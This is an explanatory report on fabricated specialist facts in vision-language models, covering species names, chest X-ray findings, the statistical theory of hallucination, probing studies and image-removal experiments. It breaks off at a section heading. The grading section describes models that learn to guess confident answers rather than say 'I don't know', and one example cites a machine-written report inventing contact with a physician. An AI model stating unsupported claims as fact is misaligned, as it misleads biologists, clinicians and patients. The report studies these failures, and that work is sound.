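# Fabricated specialist facts in vision-language models: causes, retrieval, checking and the measurement of remaining error

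## What a fabricated specialist fact is, and how the models produce text from images

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. Biologists use such models to name animals in camera-trap photographs, and radiologists are testing them for drafting reports. The text is fluent and uses the vocabulary of the field, but some of it can be false. Researchers call the false part a hallucination, meaning output stated as fact that the image or established knowledge does not support. This report covers hallucinations about specialist facts, which are claims that require domain knowledge to verify, such as a species name, a diagnostic trait (a feature that separates a group from its look-alikes) or a radiological finding.

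Staff at the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh gave ChatGPT a list of English plant names and asked for the scientific ones. For Beacons Hawkweed it returned *Hieracium beaconsense*, a name that has never existed, instead of *Hieracium breconicola*. The trial used no images, but vision-language models write names the same way. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, a review by Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), cites earlier work in which OpenAI's GPT-4V reported pleural effusions, which are collections of fluid between the lung and the chest wall, on normal chest X-rays.

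### From picture to sentence

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder is a neural network that cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each patch. The language model is the type of network that runs a text chatbot. It also works on vectors, but its vectors stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The projector, usually a small network, sits between the two and converts the patch vectors into the form that the language model takes.

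Wang and Li (2026) describe several model designs in *HalluCXR*, a benchmark (a standard test) for chest X-ray interpretation. LLaVA-NeXT feeds the projected patches directly into the language model as if they were tokens. Qwen2-VL processes the image at its original resolution, whereas many other models shrink it first. Google does not disclose how Gemini 3 Flash works. Resolution matters for specialist work because if shrinking a photograph removes a faint wing spot, no later stage can detect it.

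The language model then writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and all the text so far. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, write this probability as

P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, I)

where I is the image and tᵢ is the token in position i. The user's question counts as part of the earlier text. A decoding rule picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by probability. The program appends that token and repeats the calculation until it reaches a token that marks the end.

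This is enough to produce a Latin name that no botanist ever published. Suppose the program splits *Hieracium beaconsense* into "Hier", "acium", "beacon", "s" and "ense". Each piece reasonably follows the ones before it, because *Hieracium* is the hawkweed genus, the English name contains "Beacons", and "-ense" is a common Latin ending for places. The program never checks the finished name against a list of plants. Paez Salamanca (2026) writes in *Is conservation AI ready?* that a vision-language model is "not a taxonomic authority, distribution database, or diagnostic key".

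For each new token, the language model combines information from the image patches and the earlier words, using weights known as attention. Training shapes these weights, but no rule sets a minimum for the image. A phrase can therefore depend mainly on the words before it, as "no pneumothorax" might follow from the opening of a standard report.

The finished sentence also doesn't show how close the choice of each token was. Sanogo and Ardiccioni measure the spread of probability at each step by its entropy, −Σ P log P, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Low entropy alone is little evidence that the claim is true, because it describes only the next token. A model can give "acium" a probability close to 1 after "Hier" even when the plant in the photograph is a dandelion.

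### Models that choose from a list

A contrastive image-text model, such as CLIP or its biological counterpart BioCLIP, matches images to supplied text instead of writing its own. It has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To identify an organism, the user supplies a list of candidate labels, and the program returns the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. It may well return the wrong species, but it can return *Hieracium beaconsense* only if somebody put that name on the list.

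Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, compared the two types. They gave BioCLIP a list of 96 species and put the same names into the prompt for several vision-language models. BioCLIP can only choose from the list, but a vision-language model processes the list as part of its prompt and can still refuse, hedge or name a species outside it. Zhou and colleagues also asked the vision-language models to name the species without a list, a task for which BioCLIP has no equivalent.

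A closed list does not rule out fabrication. An animal missing from the list still gets a label from it, unless the user adds an "unknown" option. Wang and Li gave BiomedCLIP, a contrastive model, a list of chest findings and accepted every finding with a similarity score of at least 0.5. Under that rule, the model can still assign a finding to a normal film, though always one that exists in medicine.

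The difference also makes direct comparison awkward. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) use BioCLIP-2 as a reference point for vision-language models, but treat its score as an optimistic upper bound. They do so because BioCLIP-2 ranks a closed set of labels while the other models give open-ended answers, and because its training data include the collection that the test images come from.

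### Wrong about the picture or wrong about the world

*Position* (2025), a paper on multimodal models in scientific reasoning, defines hallucination as information not grounded in the input data or established knowledge. This definition contains two tests. The first, groundedness, is whether the image supports the statement, and checking it requires looking at the image or relying on a record made by someone who did. GPT-4V's error about pleural effusions was of this kind, because effusions are real and the mistake was about the film. The second test is whether the statement agrees with what the field already knows, and a reference work may be enough to check that. *Hieracium beaconsense* fails this second test whatever the photograph shows.

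The same statement can pass the test of knowledge and fail the test of groundedness. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of insect photographs, asked models to classify each insect and explain the answer. In one case the model correctly assigned a moth to Lepidoptera, the order of moths and butterflies. Its explanation cited scaled wings, which are visible in the photograph, and a coiled proboscis (the feeding tube), which is not. Moths typically have a proboscis, so the model's knowledge was correct, but the photograph didn't support the claim. If the model had instead written that the scaled wings identify a beetle, it would have cited a visible feature but got the entomology wrong.

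A statement can fail the image test because the image contradicts it or because the image does not show the relevant detail. A film of clear lungs contradicts a report of an effusion, whereas the moth photograph leaves the proboscis out of view. Alshahrani and Behzad trace the terms for these two cases to research on text, where intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones add content that the source does not contain. They also describe a scheme from nuclear medicine that separates factual hallucinations, which contradict anatomical truth, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the particular scan. Their own definition accepts the patient's clinical context as support alongside the image. A statement may therefore count as a hallucination in one study but not in another, and hallucination rates from studies with different definitions are not directly comparable.

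Detecting some species errors requires the location as well as the name and the image. Paez Salamanca describes a camera-trap sequence from Colombia that shows a small mammal. ChatGPT suggested *Bassariscus sumichrasti* based on visual resemblance. The species is real, but its documented range runs from southern Mexico to Panama and does not include Colombia. A database that only confirms whether a name exists would not detect this error.

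### Fabrication and omission

A model can omit something that is in an image as well as fabricate something that is not. Both errors occur in the examples that accompany *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), which compares machine-written reports with radiologists' reports. In one case, the model Lingshu reported a breathing tube in the windpipe where there was none. In another, it failed to mention a large pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung) on the patient's right side.

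Fabrication and omission harm patients in different ways. Wang and Li note that a fabricated pneumothorax could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, while an omitted effusion could delay drainage. The two errors also need separate counts, because a single "hallucination rate" that combines them can hide which one a model tends to make. A remedy that lowers one may raise the other. For example, a model could avoid all fabrication by reporting nothing, or all omission by listing every disease.

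### Species names and ranks

Biologists arrange living things in nested groups called ranks. For the cougar, these run from the animal kingdom through the phylum Chordata, the class Mammalia, the order Carnivora, the family Felidae (the cats) and the genus *Puma* to the species *Puma concolor*. The species name, called a binomial, consists of the genus followed by an epithet, here *concolor*. The epithet alone does not identify a species, since *Abies concolor* is a fir tree, so Rayeed and colleagues score the epithet and the full binomial as separate questions.

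Names also change. *Felis concolor* is an older name for the cougar, *Puma concolor*. If a benchmark's answer key, the set of labels or reference answers used to score models, contains only *Puma concolor*, then *Felis concolor* is marked as an error. Rayeed and colleagues therefore accept any synonym recorded by the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database. New species cause a similar difficulty. Taxonomists described the porcupine *Coendou vossi* only in 2025, and Paez Salamanca found that one had been identified by a superseded name still present in public resources.

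Zhou and colleagues use the GBIF list to sort wrong answers into real species that are not the one pictured, real genera with an invalid epithet, and genera that do not exist. The sorting is useful, but the Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh, which coordinates a world list of plants, notes that no global register of published names exists, so a name missing from a database may still be genuine. A database check also cannot distinguish knowledge from a guess that happens to match a real name. When asked for Wide-stalked Dandelion, ChatGPT returned *Taraxacum platycarpum*, apparently by translating "wide" into Greek. That name belongs to a different dandelion, found in Japan and Korea.

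An answer can also be correct but vague. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "conifer" for a Norway spruce. The paper proposes two scores that compare the path from the top of the classification to the model's answer with the path to the true label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the true path that the answer covers.

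The cougar's path above, for example, has seven steps. The answer "Felidae" has five steps, all correct, so its precision is 5/5 and its recall is 5/7. The answer *Lynx lynx* has seven steps, five of them correct, so its precision and recall are both 5/7. The two answers have equal recall, but the second has lower precision because it adds a false genus and species.

Abstention means declining to answer or answering at a coarser level, such as giving the family when the species is uncertain. Whether a model can abstain depends partly on the instructions. Chiranjeevi and colleagues told models to write "Unknown" at any rank where they lacked confidence. Paez Salamanca required a family, genus and species for every photograph as a stress test. Wrong species names from the two studies therefore mean different things, because only the first allowed models to leave the species out.

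### Radiology reports and their labels

Radiologists describe chest X-rays in prose reports, listing what is abnormal and often what is absent, as in "no pneumothorax". To score a model on thousands of films, researchers need these reports in a form a computer can compare. Much of the work on chest X-rays relies on CheXpert labels and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of de-identified films and reports from a single institution.

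CheXpert labels come from software that searches a radiology report for 14 observations, including pleural effusion, pneumothorax, fracture and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). It marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. For example, if a report says "Small left effusion. No pneumothorax. Possible pneumonia.", the software should mark effusion as positive, pneumothorax as negative and pneumonia as uncertain. The software processes only the text, so apart from its mistakes, the labels record what the radiologist chose to write.

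This affects what counts as a fabrication. If a radiologist looking for pneumonia leaves an old rib fracture out of the report, a model that correctly mentions the fracture will appear to have invented it. Wang and Li also define "normal" narrowly, as a film with no positive CheXpert finding. They don't penalise a model for fabrication when it mentions an uncertain finding, and they count an omission only when it leaves out a confirmed one.

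Reports also contain statements that the image alone cannot support, such as comparisons with earlier scans or notes of telephone calls. A model that learns from reports can learn to produce such statements. One machine-written report in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* includes an invented statement about communication with a physician. A scoring system built on the 14 observations has no category for such a statement.

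### Terms for remedies and for measurement

Retrieval means fetching outside text, images or records and giving them to the model before it answers. *DeepTaxon* (2026), for instance, describes a system that compares a photograph with labelled specimens from an index. A checker is any rule, database, tool or second model that tests an output after the model has written it. The GBIF lookup can serve as a checker. So can the model described in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues, 2025), which was built to detect wrong findings and locations in machine-written reports.

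A judge model is a language model that researchers use to label other models' outputs as right or wrong. Wang and Li gave theirs the CheXpert labels, the radiologist's report and the output under test. A judge that relies on such records has no evidence for findings they omit, such as the rib fracture.

A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct outputs that it lets pass. The residual error rate is the share of items still wrong after all retrieval, checking and filtering. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine-written captions are wrong, and a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It removes 80 wrong captions and 90 correct ones. That leaves 830 captions, 20 of them wrong, for a residual error rate of about 2.4%. This calculation requires knowing how many captions were wrong at the start, which in practice nobody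 does.

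## Theory and probing: why rare specialist facts are guessed

Language models seldom get famous facts wrong, and their errors are concentrated on obscure ones, such as the scientific name of Beacons Hawkweed. A statistical theory explains part of this pattern: some facts are so rare in the training text that a model has little to base its answer on except the form such answers usually take. The theory covers only text, but a vision-language model can also lose the fact between processing the photograph and writing the sentence. Other researchers have therefore examined the models' internal vectors to find where this loss occurs.

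### Facts that no rule predicts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, from arbitrary ones. A model can use a rule to work out that 17 is less than 252,395, but it cannot work out what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday if that fact was absent from its training data. In biology, a model can infer that an unfamiliar beetle has six legs, because insects do, but it cannot reliably infer the epithet *breconicola* from the plant's English name.

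A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text to estimate how often new text would contain facts that the training text lacks. Suppose a naturalist's notebook holds ten records: four of one moth species, three of another, and one each of three more. Three of the ten records are of species that appear once, so the method estimates a chance of about 30% that the next record will be of a new species. Likewise, if 30% of the training text's statements of some kind contain facts that appear only once, about 30% of further statements of that kind would contain facts that the text lacks.

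The once-seen facts are used only to estimate how many errors to expect, and a model may have memorised every one of them. The predicted errors concern facts that the training text never contained.

Calibration connects the missing facts to false statements. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Training pushes a base model, which is a model that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further tuning, towards the same property. It therefore writes about obscure moths roughly as often as people do. People who write about such moths usually have the facts in front of them, and the model does not. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

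hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and M is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors and at most one fact per document, and that the model writes without a prompt. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, so they do little to weaken the lower bound. A more important assumption is that no unseen candidate fact is much more likely to be true than the others.

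The bound also covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to articles usually occur many times, in bibliographies, indexes and authors' own pages, so the theory does not explain why models invent them. Scientific names also occur many times, because checklists and databases copy them from one another. If a model fails on a name that ten databases list, the failure must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

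### The bound for questions and answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their setup, the model sorts a mixture of statements, half true and half random falsehoods of the same form, by calling a statement valid if its own probability for the statement exceeds a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate in writing statements is at least about twice its error rate in sorting them, minus correction terms. If the statements follow no pattern and the model never saw them, it cannot sort them well, so it cannot avoid errors when it writes.

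For arbitrary facts the proof gives a specific number. Each question c has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training data consist of N questions with their responses, some of which may be "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that occur exactly once with an actual answer, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

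err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers available for question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number over all questions. The 2 above it counts the acceptable responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sample. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It compares the total probability the model gives to all responses it rates above 1/min|E_c| with the total share of those same responses in the training distribution.

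One example is the question of which plant genus a given moth's caterpillars eat, where 500 genera are possible and so 499 answers are wrong. In this example, the training data contains a million such questions with answers, 300,000 of them about moths that occur only once, and δ is 0.02. The second term is 2/499, or 0.004, and the third is (35 + 6 × 13.8)/1,000, or 0.118. Subtracting both terms and δ from the singleton rate of 0.3 shows that the model must err on at least 15.8% of questions, about half the singleton rate. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes and for a question with only ten possible answers.

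| Question | N | sr | 2/min\|E_c\| | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host plant, 500 genera | 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.118 | 0.020 | 0.158 |
| Host plant, 500 genera | 100,000,000 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.261 |
| Host plant, 500 genera | 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.004 | 0.903 | 0.020 | −0.627 |
| Wing colour, 10 colours | 1,000,000 | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.118 | 0.020 | −0.060 |

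A negative lower bound is true but uninformative, because an error rate cannot be below zero. The common summary, that models' hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, therefore holds only for large samples and questions with many possible answers. The 2025 theorem is still much tighter than the 2023 one. For the host plants, the third term of the 2023 bound would subtract 300/499, or 0.60, which is more than the singleton rate and would make the bound negative.

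The bound is also only a minimum, so a model's error rate may be higher. Kalai and colleagues show how close to this minimum a good model can get. An efficient, perfectly calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with probability at least 99%. In the first row of the table, this upper limit is 31.2%.

The assumption that answers are independent does not hold for species traits. Related moths often feed on related plants, so a model with information on the rest of a genus can guess a host plant correctly far more often than once in 500 tries. This lowers the error rate but makes the remaining errors harder to spot, because the wrong plant will often be one that a close relative of the moth eats.

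For questions with few possible answers, the paper has a separate result that doesn't depend on rarity. If every question has exactly one acceptable response and at least C choices, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given design can reach on the sorting task. The paper's example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" that decides it lies too far back. It is wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common.

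The same reasoning applies to pictures. Suppose two equally common moths differ only in a faint wing spot, and the program shrinks every photograph until the spot disappears. The language model then receives the same input for both species and must misname at least half of the moths. More training text would not help, because the error comes from the program's design and can occur even when the difference between the species is common knowledge.

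### Why abstention escapes the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because of the term δ. Suppose 5% of the responses in the training data are "I don't know". The model gives that reply a probability of 1 on every question, so its high-probability responses have a total probability of 1 under the model and 0.05 in the data. δ is therefore 0.95, and the lower bound falls below zero.

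Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and set to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly. Base models imitate text well, and the paper explains why their δ should be small. If a model gave its high-probability responses too much total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a constant below 1 would reduce the training loss. Once training has settled at a minimum, no such improvement remains.

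Later tuning can break this link. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The once-seen bound therefore applies to the base model before tuning and does not set a fixed error rate for the finished product that a biologist or radiologist uses.

### What the theory leaves out about images

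Kalai and colleagues allow the training distribution to include images, but their examples are all text, and the singleton rate is hard to define for photographs. Almost every photograph is unique, so if the photograph counts as part of the question, nearly every question occurs only once and the singleton rate approaches 1, even for questions about cougars. Yet a model can recognise a cougar in a new photograph because cougars look alike. Recognition follows a pattern, so the theorem for arbitrary facts doesn't apply to it. The theorem applies more naturally to recalling a fact about the species that the photograph doesn't show.

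The theory also explains little about groundedness errors, in which a model contradicts a source document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must make such errors, because comparing the output with the source would expose them. An X-ray is also a source. GPT-4V has reported pleural effusions on normal films, and the once-seen bound does not explain this error because effusions were hardly a rare subject in the model's training text.

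The framework also does not cover errors that depend on information outside the question and answer. ChatGPT's assignment of a Colombian mammal to a Central American species is one such error if the user left out the location. Kalai and colleagues list this hidden context as a limitation and suggest extending the model to include it.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Tuning can teach a model to abstain, but tuned models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

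A model that can identify 70 of 100 photographs with certainty scores 70 if it abstains on the rest. A second model that identifies the same 70, guesses on the other 30 and is right a fifth of the time scores 76, but it also gives 24 false names. A developer who selects models by score will choose the second. In radiology, the best guess under uncertainty is often a common finding, so this kind of scoring rewards over-reporting common findings.

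The paper examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses on a scale and may give partial credit, though an honest refusal can still score below a fluent answer with errors. None of the ten is dedicated to species identification or radiology, so the count shows what developers of general-purpose models optimise for but does not show how specialist tests treat abstention.

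As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so a model with 60% confidence in a species name would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by giving it and would do better by abstaining. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 points for a target of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target matters because the model otherwise has no information about how much risk is acceptable.

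The scheme has no category for a partial answer such as "some kind of hawkweed", which names a group but not the species. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. For species, the hierarchical scores of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues partly fill this gap by crediting a correct family or genus.

The arithmetic of the grading argument is correct, but its claim about causes is less certain because it relies on the survey of benchmarks and assumes that developers train towards them. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that tuned copies of the same model, one under each scoring rule, and then counted each copy's fabrications on questions outside the test.

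### Recognising the species, then recalling the fact

A question about a photograph often requires two steps. To say what the caterpillars of a pictured moth eat, a model must recognise the moth and then recall its host plant. If it fails when either step fails, the chance of success is the product

P(correct) = P(recognises the species) × P(recalls the fact, given the species)

Suppose a model recognises 70% of the moths in 1,000 photographs and recalls the host plant for 80% of those, giving 560 correct answers. Some of the 300 misidentified moths will share a host plant with the species the model mistook them for. If that produces the right answer for a fifth of the 300, the score rises from 560 to 620. A benchmark that grades only the plant will count those 60 extra answers as correct even though the model misidentified the moth.

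Averages also hide how much worse the model does on rare subjects. Suppose half the photographs show common moths, with 95% success at each step, and half show rare ones, with 45% success at recognition and 65% at recall. The averages are still 70% for recognition and 80% for recall, but the model answers 90% of the questions about common moths by the two-step route and only 29% of those about rare moths.

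The product assumes that a model that can do both steps can also combine them. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) tests that assumption by comparing 14 vision-language models, with 7 to 124 billion parameters, against the language models they were built from. On tests of factual recall, 11 of the 14 did worse than the original language model.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the mechanism that recalls facts about a named entity works at a certain depth. A written name is available from the bottom layer. The weaker vision-language models recognised the entity in a picture only in later layers, too late for this mechanism to use it, while the better models recognised it early enough.

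The evidence comes from five of the models, three with a large loss of recall and two with a small one. It includes activation patching, in which researchers copy internal vectors from one model run into another and check whether the answer changes. Recall improved when they copied the entity's representation from the original language model into the vision-language model. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

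Recall also improved when the prompt asked the model to reason in writing before answering. This fits the explanation, because the species name, once written, re-enters the model's bottom layer as text. Biologists could therefore take the simple precaution of asking for the identification first and the trait second. However, if the written name is wrong, the model may recall a true fact about the wrong animal.

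The image is only part of the problem, because text-only models have a related weakness. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of questions that link two facts through an intermediate one, as the species links the photograph to the host plant. Models often fail on the combined question even when they can answer each half separately. Analyses of their internals show that higher layers often don't use an intermediate fact the model has correctly retrieved.

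### What the encoder keeps and the language model leaves unused

Recognition can fail because the image encoder lost the detail or because the language model did not turn it into the right word. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, distinguished between these causes in models that are now old. They tested ten vision-language models on four sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and everyday things, and smaller sets of flowers, cars and general objects.

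Their main tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors while leaving the model unchanged. If the probe can name the class, the vectors must contain the information needed to identify it. The table gives the results, in percentages, for LLaVA1.5-7B, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP.

| Photographs | Model names the class freely | Probe on the model's last layer | Trained classifier on the CLIP encoder | Model after training its projector |
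|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 22.8 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Flowers | 5.9 | 96.2 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Cars | 0.0 | 82.8 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| General objects | 47.1 | 97.3 | 97.6 | 97.5 |

The model correctly named 5.9% of the flowers, although its last layer held enough information to identify 96.2%. Little information was lost between the encoder and that layer, so most of the errors arose when the model converted the vectors into words.

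Some of the gap comes from the method. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the true label, so "a yellow flower" was marked wrong even though it wasn't a fabrication. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the same classes used in the test. Its success shows that the information was present, but not that the language model had ever had a chance to learn what it meant.

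Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the missing accuracy without retraining. Picking the most probable class name from the full ImageNet list, instead of letting the model write freely, raised the score to 35.3%. Correcting for names to which the model assigned high probability even without the picture raised it further, to 47.6%. Shorter lists also helped, but CLIP was still more accurate even with only two names to choose from.

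Training only the projector on labelled photographs closed the gap, as the last column of the table shows. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so its vocabulary was already adequate, and it had lacked a connection between the visual pattern and the name. Before this training, the model did best on the ImageNet classes that occurred most often in its training data. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to the once-seen argument for pictures, although here the rare item is a pairing of image and name, and repetition teaches a pattern.

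Rare species still lack the training data that this remedy needs. Developers can collect many labelled photographs of a common flower, but few of an insect known from a handful of specimens. The figures also don't directly measure current systems. In 2024, GPT-4 already named 51.0% of the flowers without a list of options and 79.9% with one, compared with 76.0% for the CLIP model that LLaVA used.

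Later work suggests the same for simpler visual tasks. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that failures to recognise basic shapes or do simple visual arithmetic may arise in the language model, even when the encoder's representation is adequate. This may not hold for diagnostic traits, because an encoder that preserves a basic shape such as a triangle can still lose finer details, such as the hairs on a beetle's leg.

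### Whether pointing to the right place helps

If a model fails to use detail that its encoder holds, directing it to the relevant part of the image might help. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, tested this on radiology images. They use "grounding" to mean drawing a box around the relevant structure, which is narrower than the groundedness of a statement.

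The models drew poor boxes when Chen and colleagues gave them 418 requests such as "Locate the liver". The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect box scores 1. GPT-5.5 did best among the existing models, averaging 0.24, while a fixed box in the middle of every image scored 0.10. Two specialised medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0.07 and 0.05.

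The researchers next cropped the images to the correct boxes and asked 589 questions about anatomy. If poor localisation had been the main obstacle, the models should have improved. On questions with short fixed answers, all four got worse:

| Model | Whole image | Cropped to the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% |
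| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to lost context, since a crop around one lung may remove the features that show which side of the body it is on. They conclude that perception is not a recoverable bottleneck, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Cropping both directs the model to the right place and removes the surroundings, so the harm from losing context could hide the benefit of directing the model. Highlighting the region while keeping the whole image would separate the two effects. The scoring program also matched answers using rules that no human had validated.

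A further experiment shows that a model can become more accurate on a benchmark without getting better at finding the evidence in the image. Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical questions and answers alone. Its accuracy on the short-answer questions of one test, SLAKE, rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it stopped marking the evidence, and none of its 418 responses contained a usable box. Adding a small share of examples with correct boxes restored localisation, with a score of 0.36, and preserved the gain in accuracy.

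### Missing knowledge or faulty reasoning

The once-seen argument attributes fabrication to facts that a model lacks. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, however, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) attribute 64–72% of the hallucinations that remained in their tests to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

Their evidence is mainly textual. They ran 11 models on seven tasks from Med-HALT, a benchmark for medical hallucination. Three test reasoning, for example by offering a multiple-choice question in which every option is wrong. The other four test memory, for example by giving the number of a PubMed article and asking for its title. Physicians also annotated the models' answers on 20 published case reports. Alshahrani and Behzad likewise note that Med-HALT leans towards language tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a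 model misreads an X-ray.

Missing knowledge can also play a large role even when reasoning errors make up a high share of the total. Suppose a model makes 50 errors of each kind, and better training removes 30 of the knowledge errors. Reasoning then accounts for 50 of the remaining 70 errors, or 71%, although the model reasons no worse than before. Knowledge errors should be comparatively rare in medicine, since much of it appears repeatedly in textbooks and exam questions, while obscure insects have no such literature. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, urges caution with the 64% figure because it comes from a single study and dataset.

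Sorting errors by cause also takes judgement. The seven physicians who annotated the case reports agreed only moderately on the type of each hallucination, with an average overlap of 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them marked a summary as hallucinated because it left out the patient's earlier gastric bypass, but it is unclear whether poor reasoning or inattention to the text caused the omission.

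Other work supports the idea that models can have the facts and still fail. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested models on text problems and, separately, on the knowledge each problem required. Mean accuracy was 0.918 on the knowledge questions and 0.25 on the problems. Accuracy fell to 0.04 on tasks that required checking several clinical constraints jointly. The models tended to repeat their mistakes across attempts, which suggests a faulty shortcut more than random guessing.

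Questions that depend on exact details produce a different mix of errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit of answers about European heart guidelines. Among 59 confirmed entries, 42.4% involved a wrong numerical threshold, 23.7% got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, and 10.2% were invented attributions. A wrong threshold looks more like imprecise recall than failed reasoning, and a reader without the guideline at hand would miss it.

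Kim and colleagues also found that the median share of answers free of hallucination was higher for general-purpose models (76.6%) than for medical ones (51.3%). Alshahrani and Behzad suggest that training on narrow clinical text gives a model strong priors about likely findings. That may be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the gap could also reflect the age and quality of the underlying models. The medical group included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, both adapted from early LLaMA models, while the general group included newer systems such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0.

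A fairer test compares one model before and after specialist training, as Chen and colleagues did with Qwen. Qwen's scores rose on SLAKE, which supplied most of the training examples. On open questions from the other test, VQA-RAD, the share of expected content in its answers fell from 38.1% to 29.0%. Specialist training thus helped with one style of radiology question and hurt with another.

Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning can also be hard to tell apart when the question is about a picture. A vision-language model may recognise a moth in a photograph and give the correct host plant when a user types the moth's name, yet name the wrong plant when shown the photograph. An auditor who saw only the final answer might record missing knowledge, while one who knew that the model had the fact might record faulty reasoning. Written reasoning reduces hallucinations in Kim and colleagues' tests,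 and *Too Late to Recall* finds that it restores recall, so an improvement from written reasoning fits either diagnosis. To find which step failed, an auditor could ask the model for the species from the photograph, the host plant from the name, and the host plant from the photograph.

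## Experiments that remove or alter the image

Researchers cannot tell from an answer alone whether the image contributed to it. To find out, they keep the question fixed, remove or alter the image, and compare the answers. If a model diagnoses pneumonia when given an X-ray and gives the same diagnosis without it, the model did not need the X-ray to reach that answer.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two responses as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ a missing image. It treats the comparison only as a proxy, because the answer given with the image does not reveal what produced it. A model might recognise a pneumothorax when given the film, and guess "pneumothorax" from the question when the film is missing. Removing the image shows what a model can answer from text alone. To test whether the model uses an image it is given, researchers need other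 changes, such as swapping in another patient's film or covering part of the picture.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

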